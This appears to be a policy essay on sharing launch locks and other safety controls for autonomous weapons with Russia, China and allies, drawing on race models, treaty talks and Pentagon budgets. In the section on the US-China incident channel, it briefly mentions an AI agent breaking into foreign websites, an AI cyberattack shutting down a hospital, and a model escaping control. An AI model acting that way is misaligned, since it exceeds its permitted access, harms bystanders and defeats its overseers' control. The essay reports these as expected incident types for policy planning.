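In an extension of the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness cause disasters too. This fits autonomous weapons well, since a Russian drone can cause a crisis whether or not American drones are better. Each state takes less care in this extension because it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. The formula gives 45% less safety than when only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, if neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states contribute equally to the risk. This does not apply if the states were already at maximum safety.

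These race models probably exaggerate the pressure to deploy autonomous weapons. In the models, the winner takes a large prize, but slightly better drones don't usually win a war outright. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves expect countries to cut few corners on a new fighter jet or tank, because coming second is only slightly worse than coming first.

Stafford and colleagues deal most directly with sharing controls. In their model, two states race for a military or political advantage while gradually learning how to use a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster, which is worse for both states than losing.

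In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is a step ahead of the other. If the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can find it in their interest to wait. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy immediately. In this example, cutting that risk from 21% to 16% raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from roughly 4% to 17%. This assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous behaviour that suits them both.

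The result is more extreme than in the worked example because each state also reacts to the other. When one stops waiting, the other has less to gain from waiting. Stafford and colleagues found similar patterns both when there are more than two states and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

The more hostile rivals are, the more likely disaster becomes, but the more likely safety improvements are to help, because bitter rivals will deploy a dangerous technology even if it isn't made safer. Stafford and colleagues therefore do not oppose sharing safety research. They recommend sometimes waiting until the research can greatly reduce the danger, or focusing it on a less powerful version of the weapon so that governments choose that version over a riskier one.

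A rival could also promise restraint in return for help. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. In some circumstances, both states keep the bargain out of self-interest.

The worked example shows why such a pact needs continuing rewards. If the rival accepts help that cuts its failure rate to 0.04 and keeps its promise to deploy only two units, its net gain rises from 2 to 10 and expected failures fall by half. But if it accepts the help and breaks the promise, it gains 18. The United States could threaten to withhold future help, but it cannot take back a lock design it has published, so the controls that are safest to publish give it little leverage.

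No one has tested these models on autonomous weapons, and the models give conflicting answers to basic questions, such as whether more information is dangerous. *Information in risky technology races*, an online summary of some of this research, suggests sharing safety knowledge with the leading state if states that lose the race can also cause disasters, but it warns against relying too heavily on any single model, including its own.

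### Are Russia and China holding back?

Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major militaries had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes. The strike on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station suggests that this is no longer a safe assumption about Russia, which does not seem to be waiting for better controls before using such weapons in Ukraine.

Costs, factory output and unreliable targeting are more likely to limit Russia's use of autonomous weapons than the lack of a launch lock. If so, adding a lock would prevent some misuse without putting many more drones on the battlefield. But better recognition software would remove one of the limits on deployment, unreliable targeting.

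China is harder to judge because it is not fighting a comparable war and publishes little about its safeguards. Its commanders might be tightly restricting autonomous boats near American ships because they fear an accident. A lock that stops thieves from using the boats would give them little reason to loosen those restrictions, but a run-time monitor they trusted might. The monitor could still be worth sharing if it prevented most accidents, but if it reduced them only modestly, it might do more harm than good by encouraging riskier use.

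Risk compensation is probably most dangerous for weapons that governments still keep under close human control because a single failure could be catastrophic, such as autonomous systems near nuclear forces. American officials would need some idea of what was restraining a rival before offering to make such weapons safer. The objection is much weaker for cheap attack drones in an ongoing war.

### Would help make the weapons respectable?

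Some people object to sharing controls even if it would reduce accidents. They fear an American standard for "safe" autonomous weapons would make the weapons seem acceptable when many states want to ban them. Governments could cite their controls as proof that they had dealt with the problem, and manufacturers could advertise that their weapons met the standard.

Such a standard might displace the treaty that campaigners want. Before the treaty conference in Geneva in November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called for negotiations on binding rules with a fixed deadline. Their concerns included unlawful killings, biased algorithms and weaker accountability, and a coded lock addresses none of these when the authorised owner launches the weapon.

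But the three groups want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. Rules for the permitted weapons could include locks, limits on self-destruct failures and reliable records, so work on controls could contribute to a treaty. Their position is compatible with some technical standards, but not with offering them instead of a treaty.

Landmines provide evidence for both sides. In 1996 governments agreed on rules for self-destructing mines. These rules evidently did not prevent a ban, since many of those governments signed a treaty the next year banning anti-personnel mines altogether. But the United States did not join the treaty, and in 2004 it announced that it would give up long-lasting mines and keep those that destroy or disable themselves, so for at least one government the safety feature became a reason to keep the weapon.

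Publishing a lock's design would probably add little legitimacy to autonomous weapons, because the United States and Russia already legitimise them far more by building and using them. A joint programme with official visits and a signing ceremony would be harder to defend. The United States could limit the legitimacy it adds by publishing its standard without endorsing any particular weapon and by stating that a lock does not make an attack lawful. Feaver and Niou's purists would still object, since they put the rule against the weapons first. Readers who think a ban is achievable have good reason to agree with them, but those who expect the weapons to spread anyway should give more weight to preventing accidents.

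### Would locks strengthen authoritarian governments?

Locks also help rulers control their own armed forces. If officers need codes from the capital, a regiment that turns against the government cannot use its drones. American help with locks could therefore keep Chinese or Russian leaders in power through a revolt that many of their citizens might welcome.

This objection is more serious for drones than for nuclear weapons, because armed drones could be very useful against protesters in a government's own capital, where it can hardly use a nuclear warhead. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, troops did not storm the Russian parliament, partly because some commanders refused to take part. A government with enough autonomous weapons would need fewer people to obey such an order.

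However, the autonomy causes most of that damage with or without a lock. A lock's main political effect is to keep the weapons from rebels, who are not necessarily better than the government. In June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group seized a military headquarters in southern Russia, shot down several Russian aircraft and marched towards Moscow. If Wagner had also had thousands of working autonomous weapons, it would have endangered Russian civilians and possibly other countries.

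An authoritarian government would soon have its own locks even if the United States refused to share them, since its engineers already know the necessary cryptography. It also has an unusually strong motive to develop locks that protect it from its own officers. American help would matter more for controls that prevent accidents, because the government might otherwise neglect them. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may worry less than democracies about a disaster. If so, races that involve autocracies are more dangerous, and democracies respond by taking less care over safety themselves.

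The controls also differ in how much power they give the ruler. A code divided between two officers lets either one refuse to launch, which could stop an unlawful order, although the government still chooses the officers. An expiry timer is more worrying because, if only the central government can renew a drone's authorisation, it can disarm a disobedient regiment within days without sending soldiers. The United States could publish a version that lets local commanders renew their own drones, but the recipient could easily change it. Leaving the timer out of a shared standard would avoid helping rulers control their forces this way, but it would also remove a useful protection against militias that loot a depot.

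## Would Russia, China or other states want the help and trust it?

China and Russia both have uses for better controls, but neither is likely to put American hardware or software into its weapons. They are more likely to read a published American standard and build their own version. Allies are easier to work with, but they have sometimes turned down American ciphers. Britain also decided it did not need coded locks on its nuclear weapons.

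### What China says it wants

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that also contains the 1996 rules on mines. It urged governments to keep weapons under human control, make sure people can suspend them at any time, and reduce the risk that military AI spreads. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed much of this nine months earlier. China repeated its call for prudence and human control in a white paper on arms control in November 2025.

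Such papers are easy to publish, and they reveal nothing about how Chinese drones work. But China also has a diplomatic reason to fit controls. In 2022 it gave the treaty talks a definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon with five features: the weapon kills, it acts with no human involvement from start to finish, nobody can stop it once it has started, it attacks indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that people did not expect. A drone that obeys an abort command lacks the third feature, so China could call it acceptable. An off-switch that fails under jamming might serve that diplomatic purpose as well as a reliable one.

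China's leaders also have a domestic reason to want locks. The armed forces belong to the Communist Party, and in most units a commander shares authority with a political commissar. A launch code split between the two would fit this arrangement. The Party has reason to worry about its officers' loyalty. In October 2025 it expelled nine senior officers, including one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that commands the armed forces, officially for corruption.

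Chinese military researchers worry about whether the weapons will work. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2017 to 2022 for a study published in 2024. Many of the researchers doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat, and complained about poor data, sensors and testing. Journal articles are not official policy, and these predate most of the autonomous weapons now in use. But they suggest that Chinese engineers would most want methods for testing recognition software, which the United States has good reason to keep secret, and would be less interested in a code lock.

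China is also much prouder than it was in 1982, when its weapons scientists asked Harold Agnew for help with nuclear locks. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the planned AI talks that the United States would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He doubted that there would be talks if China were ahead. A Chinese official who wanted to adopt an American lock would have to explain to his superiors how this differed from accepting the American practices and values Bessent had described.

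### Russia wants to choose its own controls

Russia holds that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that each state should decide for itself how to control them. In a 2022 paper for the treaty talks, it listed ways to do this, including making the weapons more reliable, limiting their targets, operating time and area, testing them in realistic conditions, and letting operators intervene and switch off the automatic mode. American engineers could have proposed the same measures. The Russian defence ministry also adopted principles for weapons with AI in 2022, so the commission's remark that Russia had published nothing like the American directive is out of date.

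This means that Russia could accept a voluntary standard without changing its official position, as long as nobody inspected its weapons. It doesn't prove that Russian drones have the controls on the list, and the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia suggests that some have very few.

The United States currently has no obvious forum in which to offer such help. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit, and Trump also met Putin separately, according to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three leaders promised dialogues on minimising nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for their countries, Kang reports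 in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. They announced no concrete arms control agreement.

National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges* reports that the leaders also expressed interest in working together on United Nations reform, fossil fuels and curbing the International Criminal Court, but it does not list autonomous weapons. If the nuclear dialogues begin, they might be the best place to discuss locks on autonomous weapons with Russia, because the officials there would already know what a permissive action link is. The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange also grew out of earlier work on another nuclear subject. The war in Ukraine makes any such offer much harder, since a lock that stops Ukrainian troops from reusing captured Russian drones would directly help the Russian army.

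### Allies and other exporters

Allies already buy American weapons, train with American forces and, in NATO, write common technical standards with the United States. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing states agree, among other things, that they should be able to disengage or deactivate weapons that behave in unintended ways. A standard for code locks would be a modest addition to this work, and allies would be the first to find any mistakes in it.

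But allies do not always want locks. The BBC reported in 2007 that British airmen had armed their nuclear bombs until 1998 with a key like that of a bicycle lock. When a scientific adviser pressed for coded locks in the 1960s, the Royal Navy replied that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. British missile submarines can still fire without a code from London. Distrust of American technology can hardly explain this, since the United States had no closer nuclear partner than Britain. The Navy saw no need for coded locks because it trusted its officers to obey orders.

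Turkey is a NATO member and one of the largest exporters of armed drones. It learned the risk of relying on foreign parts in October 2020, when Canada suspended exports of the targeting cameras for Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drones because Azerbaijan was flying the drones against Armenia. Canada cancelled the permits the following April, and a Turkish company supplied its own camera. Turkey would probably accept a NATO lock standard that it could build into its own products, but it would have strong reason to refuse one that let the United States decide which customers could fly its drones.

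Israel works closely with the American arms industry. Its companies could help design a lock, and they sell to enough countries to spread it. But in the 1990s Israel sold China the Harpy, a loitering munition that finds and attacks radars by itself, and in 2004 and 2005 the United States pressed Israel hard not to upgrade China's Harpies. American officials would want to agree beforehand on what Israeli companies could pass on.

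Iran is the least likely recipient. It has fought the United States this year, deliberately supplies militias with drones, and has long been a target of sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran's security services would soon question any engineer who proposed installing American security software in the country's drones.

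### Why they would suspect the gift

A recipient's greatest fear is that the supplier has kept secret access to the controls. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. They rigged the machines so that they could read the messages of customers, who included Iran, India and Pakistan. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation in 2020. The Soviet Union and China were rightly suspicious of the machines and never bought them.

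Rigged hardware can also do physical harm. In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon after Israel had hidden explosives in them and arranged for Hezbollah to buy them. After that attack, an army is unlikely to install sealed electronics from an enemy next to a warhead.

The second fear is that the controls would let a foreign country switch the weapons off. Pakistan had the same fear about American nuclear locks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip maker Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors or kill switches. By November 2026 China was ordering few of the more advanced H200 chips. Bessent said this was because China was building up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should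 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Distrust may well have contributed too.

Friendly governments worry about this too. In March 2025 several European countries asked whether the United States could disable the F-35 fighters they had bought. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no kill switch, but the buyers still rely on American software updates and spare parts, so a hostile administration could gradually ground the aircraft by withholding them. In wartime, disruptions in satellite support for Ukraine's drones have undermined Kyiv, according to an Associated Press report in the Brandon Sun.

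Even a small suspicion is enough reason to refuse an offer. Suppose a Chinese general has 10,000 drones and expects an enemy to capture 100 usable ones in a war. A perfect lock would stop the enemy from using those 100 against his troops, but a hidden American switch in the lock could disable all 10,000. Assuming, as before, that a drone does as much harm in enemy hands as it does good in friendly ones, he should refuse the lock if he thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the Americans have hidden a switch and would use it.

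Russia's use of Nvidia computers in its drones is weak evidence that it would trust controls supplied by the American government. Russia apparently got the computers through resale markets, so Nvidia could not easily have tampered with the units bound for Russia. The American government could easily tamper with equipment it delivered officially to the Russian army. Russia also had few alternatives to the Nvidia computers, whereas it can make a code lock itself.

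The third fear is that accepting help would expose secrets about a state's weapons. A government that asks how to stop its drones from attacking the wrong vehicles admits that they do so, and an enemy can use that information. Even agreeing to a test could reveal how long a weapon takes to start up or what happens when it loses its satellite signal. China's nuclear scientists had the same worry in the 1990s when they declined to compare seismic readings from mines. Secrecy also has some military value for a weaker state, because an opponent who doesn't know how good its weapons are must prepare for them to be very good.

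### Reagan offers to share missile defence

Gorbachev received a much more ambitious offer of shared technology. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, partly in space. The Soviet government feared that, with working defences, the United States could strike first and then shoot down whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left. Reagan responded by offering to share the technology, and repeated the offer to Gorbachev at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986.

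Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the offer to share missile defence seriously. He said the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil equipment, automatic machine tools or dairy equipment, and that sharing missile defence would be a second American revolution. The two men came close to agreeing to eliminate ballistic missiles, and perhaps all nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Gorbachev's demand to confine missile defence research to laboratories.

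Reagan appears to have meant his promise to share missile defence, but few of his officials supported it. His sincerity would not have helped much, because the shield would have taken many years to build and he had to leave office in January 1989. A later president would have had to keep the promise, under scrutiny from Congress. Missile defence would also have failed the test in the commission's endnote 32 by a wide margin, because it would have greatly strengthened whichever country had it.

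A Chinese negotiator could make nearly the same argument as Gorbachev today, by asking why the United States would help the Chinese army with its drones if it won't let Chinese companies rent advanced chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

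The United States can publish the design of a code lock before asking for anything, so China would not have to believe a promise. Reagan had no such answer to doubts about his shield. Continuing help, such as incident data or negative guidance, is harder to trust because a later president could stop it. Trump has two years left in office, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* points out, and much of the recent warmth depends on his personal rapport with Xi.

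### Open designs, built at home

Most of the fear of hidden access would disappear if the recipient built everything itself. Chinese engineers could write their own program from a published description, run it on Chinese chips and generate their own keys. The United States could supply sample inputs with the correct outputs, so the engineers could check their program without showing it to anyone. The United States would never handle a Chinese weapon or need to know which weapons had the lock.

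A published design could still contain a deliberate weakness, and other countries have good reason to look for one. The National Security Agency designed two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for small devices with little computing power, which might include cheap drones. It published the ciphers in 2013 and tried to have them adopted as an international standard. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all friendly countries, were among those who resisted. They remembered the random number generator with the suspected back door. In 2018 delegates to the International Organization for Standardization refused to add Simon and Speck to its general encryption standards, although nobody had found a back door in either.

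Russian designs arouse the same suspicion. In 2019 the French cryptographer Léo Perrin showed that a table of numbers central to two Russian standards had a hidden mathematical structure. The designers had said they chose the table at random. No one has found an attack that uses this structure, but it is hard to see how the structure could have arisen by chance.

A lock standard can avoid the dispute by specifying only the procedure and letting each country choose its own cipher. China could then use its national cipher, SM4, and the United States could use AES. The two countries' tokens would not work with each other's drones, but neither country wants them to.

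The American contribution would then be little more than a few pages of procedures. These could still help an engineer in Beijing seek money for locks, because he could argue that the Americans consider locks necessary. The procedures would also give the two militaries common terms for discussing an accident.

Exposure is harder to prevent. Countries could exchange general questions, such as how locks behave in the cold, and keep the answers about their own weapons secret. A recipient could also test its locks at home and announce only that it follows the standard. Other governments could not check that claim, so they would be safer but not much reassured.

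### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began new talks on AI in September 2026. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes candid exchanges during economic and trade consultations. During Xi's state visit a few days later, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence".

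The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence" and an incident channel, but they did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That would rule out an international inspectorate, but it would not stop the two countries from following the same published procedure, because neither would be governing the other.

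Experts expect the channel to handle mostly incidents involving civilian systems. In interviews with VOA, the American international broadcaster, one gave the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country, and another described an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. They did not expect the two sides to discuss technological cooperation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. A similar rule for weapons would require navies to report their accidents to the officials who run the channel.

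In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent came closer to the subject of controls. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* has nearly the same words. He was talking about models that companies release, so the exchange is poorly suited to weapons software. He also said that both sides should harbour no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

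If American officials share methods for testing general AI, Chinese companies could still use them to test weapons, since one that learns to test image recognition for civilian use can apply the same methods to a drone.

After Trump met Xi on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", AsiaOne reported. These are very different commitments. The first would forbid a loitering munition that picks its own targets, and even a ship's automatic defences. The second might cover an invasion or a large missile attack but exclude all small drones.

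The narrower reading is more plausible because the Pentagon's directive permits weapons that attack without further human action. In the Chinese account that Global Times relayed, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The agreement extends a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

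UDN reported that the United States and China had confirmed 27 November for their next round of AI talks. Three days before that date, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as planned for that month. It is not clear whether the meeting took place. A preview by a Chinese commentary account, republished by Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed three likely subjects, none of them weapons: how to classify AI risks, how to report incidents such as a model escaping control, and how to bring China and other countries more fully into AI governance.

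This is not surprising, since a treasury secretary and a vice-premier for the economy lead the talks. They have no authority over how an army locks its drones, and their staffs lack the expertise to judge whether a lock is good. To discuss weapons, the dialogue would need a separate group of officers and weapons engineers, and American law may restrict their meetings. The existing channel could still be useful after an accident at sea. If China used it to admit a software fault within the first hour, that would help a great deal, provided that the Chinese navy had told the sender the truth.

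### The treaty talks in Geneva

Russia and the United States both take part in the CCW, whose members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The members' experts had already agreed on elements for a possible instrument but not on its legal force, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The CCW then held its review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

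About 100 countries wanted binding rules. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, but not China. Opposition from the United States and Russia had been visible since the expert talks in September, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

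Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, gives a detailed account of how the text was weakened in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegates had added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday they tried a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia rejected all of those words. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

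Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold says the United States also weakened the text, and he thinks both countries got what they wanted. The resulting text gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said a binding treaty was still possible, according to A News.

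The outcome disappoints supporters of a ban, but it may suit technical controls well. The two countries that most visibly resisted binding rules could both accept a voluntary annex on locks, self-destruction and records, since each has already endorsed most of these ideas in its own papers. The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A list of controls would be a form of regulation, and the treaty's mine protocol shows that the treaty can include such technical detail.

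Even a voluntary annex would be slow to negotiate because the conference works by consensus, and Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's first day. States that want a treaty may leave to negotiate one elsewhere, as many did over landmines. They would then have little reason to spend two years in Geneva improving controls for countries that refuse to be bound by a treaty.

### The summit in A Coruña

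A separate series of summits on responsible military AI is not tied to a treaty, and no state has a veto. Russia was not invited to the first, held in The Hague in 2023, where China endorsed a general call to action. The second, held in Seoul in 2024, produced a more detailed document, which the United States supported but China did not endorse.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed 20 principles, Reuters reported. The principles included human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. The United States and China declined to sign.

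The principles are not binding, so the United States gained little freedom by refusing them, and the refusal made a later American offer of controls less convincing. Officials in Beijing or Ankara could reasonably ask why Washington wanted them to adopt its standard for a weapon lock when it would not endorse a general statement in favour of testing. The United States could answer by fitting the locks to its own weapons first and publishing the standard with its allies, which would not require a summit or China's signature.

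## What do American budgets and laws allow?

Neither Congress nor the Departments of Defense and Energy appear to have funded a research programme under the commission's recommendation on autonomous weapons. Both departments pay for related work, and some of it could produce a lock for drones. American law would let them publish the design for anyone to read, but would block almost any direct help to Chinese or Russian engineers.

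### A recommendation without a price

The commission recommended funding amounts for many of its proposals. Its *Funding Recommendation Table* (2021) includes items as small as $1 million a year for science envoys, but none from the chapter on autonomous weapons. The commissioners may not have meant anything by this, because the table also omits the chapters on intellectual property and technology protection.

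Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) lists the commission's requests by agency. The Department of Energy's entries are $25 million for AI data and $400 million for the first year of semiconductor research. The commission also wanted $8 billion a year for the Department of Defense's AI research. The department could have spent some of that money on locks, but it didn't have to, because the money could also have gone to many other projects.

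Federal Budget IQ called the whole request, more than $170 billion over several years, "aspirational". The commission did not specify an amount, office or schedule for the locks, so a member of Congress who wanted to fund them would have had to work those out.

### What happened after 2021

In section 247 of the defence act for fiscal year 2022, Congress ordered the secretary of defense to report whether the department would carry out each of the commission's recommendations, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*. He had to give either a plan or a reason for refusing, and to brief the defence committees on the funding. The department had to provide at least one report and one briefing in each of fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

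The Pentagon should therefore have told Congress what it thought of the locks, but its answer does not appear to be public. The order did not cover the Department of Energy. Even people who wanted Congress to adopt more of the commission's ideas had other priorities. One contributor to a CNAS commentary (2021) named recruitment and research infrastructure.

The budget for protecting weapons against tampering is a rough test of whether the recommendation had any effect. The Air Force runs the main programme for the whole department. In February 2019, two years before the commission reported, the U.S. Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency* (2019) set out planned spending up to fiscal year 2024. HigherGov's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency*, a summary of the budget documents, lists actual spending.

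| Fiscal year | Planned in 2019 | Actually spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $52.3 million | $50.7 million |
| 2023 | $50.0 million | $49.9 million |
| 2024 | $53.7 million | $49.3 million |

Spending over the three years was about $6 million below the old plan, which suggests that the commission did not persuade the Pentagon to "double down". Congress then approved $65.8 million for 2025, and the Air Force requested $63.0 million for 2026. The reason for the increase is unclear, but it came too late to be an obvious response to the commission's 2021 report.

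A small project on locks could still exist inside a larger budget line. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* found that the Pentagon's AI research budget is ambiguous, which makes oversight difficult. In basic research, three broad programmes received about 80% of the money counted as AI, but they also funded projects unrelated to AI. Secret programmes, which account for $58.7 billion of the research request for fiscal year 2027, are even harder to trace. But it would be strange to keep a programme entirely secret if it was meant to develop something the United States might share with Russia and China.

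The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set security rules for the AI it buys, including protection against tampering and theft. These rules may push contractors to protect their recognition models better, but the act provides no money to develop a launch lock.

### The nearest programmes

The table shows the budget lines closest to the recommendation, in millions of dollars. The figures come from the Department of War's list of research and testing budgets, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The last column shows what the department requested in April 2026, not what Congress approved, for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

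| Budget line | 2025, spent | 2026, total | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army anti-tamper work | 7.3 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Navy anti-tamper work | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Defense Exportability Program | 15.2 | 506.7 | 5.9 |
| Trusted and assured microelectronics (two lines) | 933.9 | 682.0 | 207.9 |
| Munitions research with the Department of Energy | 19.2 | 33.6 | 45.4 |
| DARPA, all programmes | 4,409.0 | 4,788.5 | 5,039.4 |
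| Independent operational and live-fire testing | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |
| Test and evaluation science and technology | 304.6 | 1,674.1 | 3,834.1 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | – | 225.9 | 54,599.7 |

Anti-tamper work covers the housing around the electronics. The Air Force programme develops secure processors, intrusion sensors and "tamper penalties", the department's term for what a device does to itself when someone opens it. It also keeps a library of protective technologies, runs a laboratory that tests them, and checks the protection plans of other weapons programmes. This work would be very useful for protecting a captured drone, but nobody in the programme appears to be responsible for writing a standard for launch locks.

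The Defense Exportability Program pays designers to plan for foreign sales from the beginning, according to HigherGov's *Defense Exportability Program*. Adding protection to a finished weapon usually costs more than designing it in. The program received about $3 million a year from 2016 to 2018, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Defense Exportability Program* (2017). In 2026 it received an extra $500 million from the tax and spending law that Congress passed in July 2025, and the regular budget request then fell back to $5.9 million.

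Even a small part of that $500 million could pay for a common launch lock on exported drones. But the programme serves allies and partners and is meant to keep them from learning too much about the weapons they buy, so the officials who run it have no reason to study what a rival would accept.

The Pentagon asked for about 70% less for its trusted microelectronics programme in 2027 than it had in 2026. The programme helps it get chips that nobody has altered during manufacture. The cut is worrying because a lock can be no more reliable than the chip that runs it. Some of the work may have moved to other budget lines, so the real cut could be smaller.

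### DARPA's work on machines that stay under control

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has probably come closest to solving the problem of reprogramming. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, which started in 2012, rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and an unmanned helicopter. The engineers separated the flight controls from less important programs with a small piece of software, seL4, whose central properties they could prove mathematically. Professional hackers then got full control of the part of the helicopter's computer that ran its camera, but could not reach the flight controls.

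The developers released seL4 as open-source software in 2014, so Russian and Chinese engineers can already use it. The Pentagon has helped fund a strong protection against tampering that anyone can download, which is a useful precedent. But seL4 does not stop a thief from launching a stolen drone in the normal way.

A later programme, Assured Autonomy, dealt with malfunctions. In one project, a neural network used a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway, and a separate run-time monitor slowed or stopped the aircraft when the network's output looked unreliable. A similar monitor could keep a drone inside its permitted area.

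In 2024 DARPA started ASIMOV, a programme to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous system could handle it. These measures might help commanders decide where not to use a weapon, but they cannot physically restrain one. The Pentagon's budget list does not give separate amounts for any of these programmes, so DARPA's $5 billion request gives very little indication of how much it spends on control.

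### More money for test equipment, less for independent testers

The Pentagon's testing office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and it does not report to the officials who develop them. The Department of War's 2027 budget request would give the office two thirds less than it received in 2026. Funding for live-fire tests, which use real munitions to show how weapons and vehicles perform, would fall from $108 million to $11 million.

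The budget list gives no reason, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere.

Other testing budgets are growing. The request for test and evaluation science and technology, which develops new ways of testing, is more than twelve times what the department spent in 2025. This could pay for better ranges and simulators, some of which may be useful for autonomous weapons. But the department would still need people to reject a drone that mistakes buses for armoured carriers, preferably people whose careers don't depend on the drone entering service.

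The cut comes at a bad time because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, weapons that learn can need new tests after a change.

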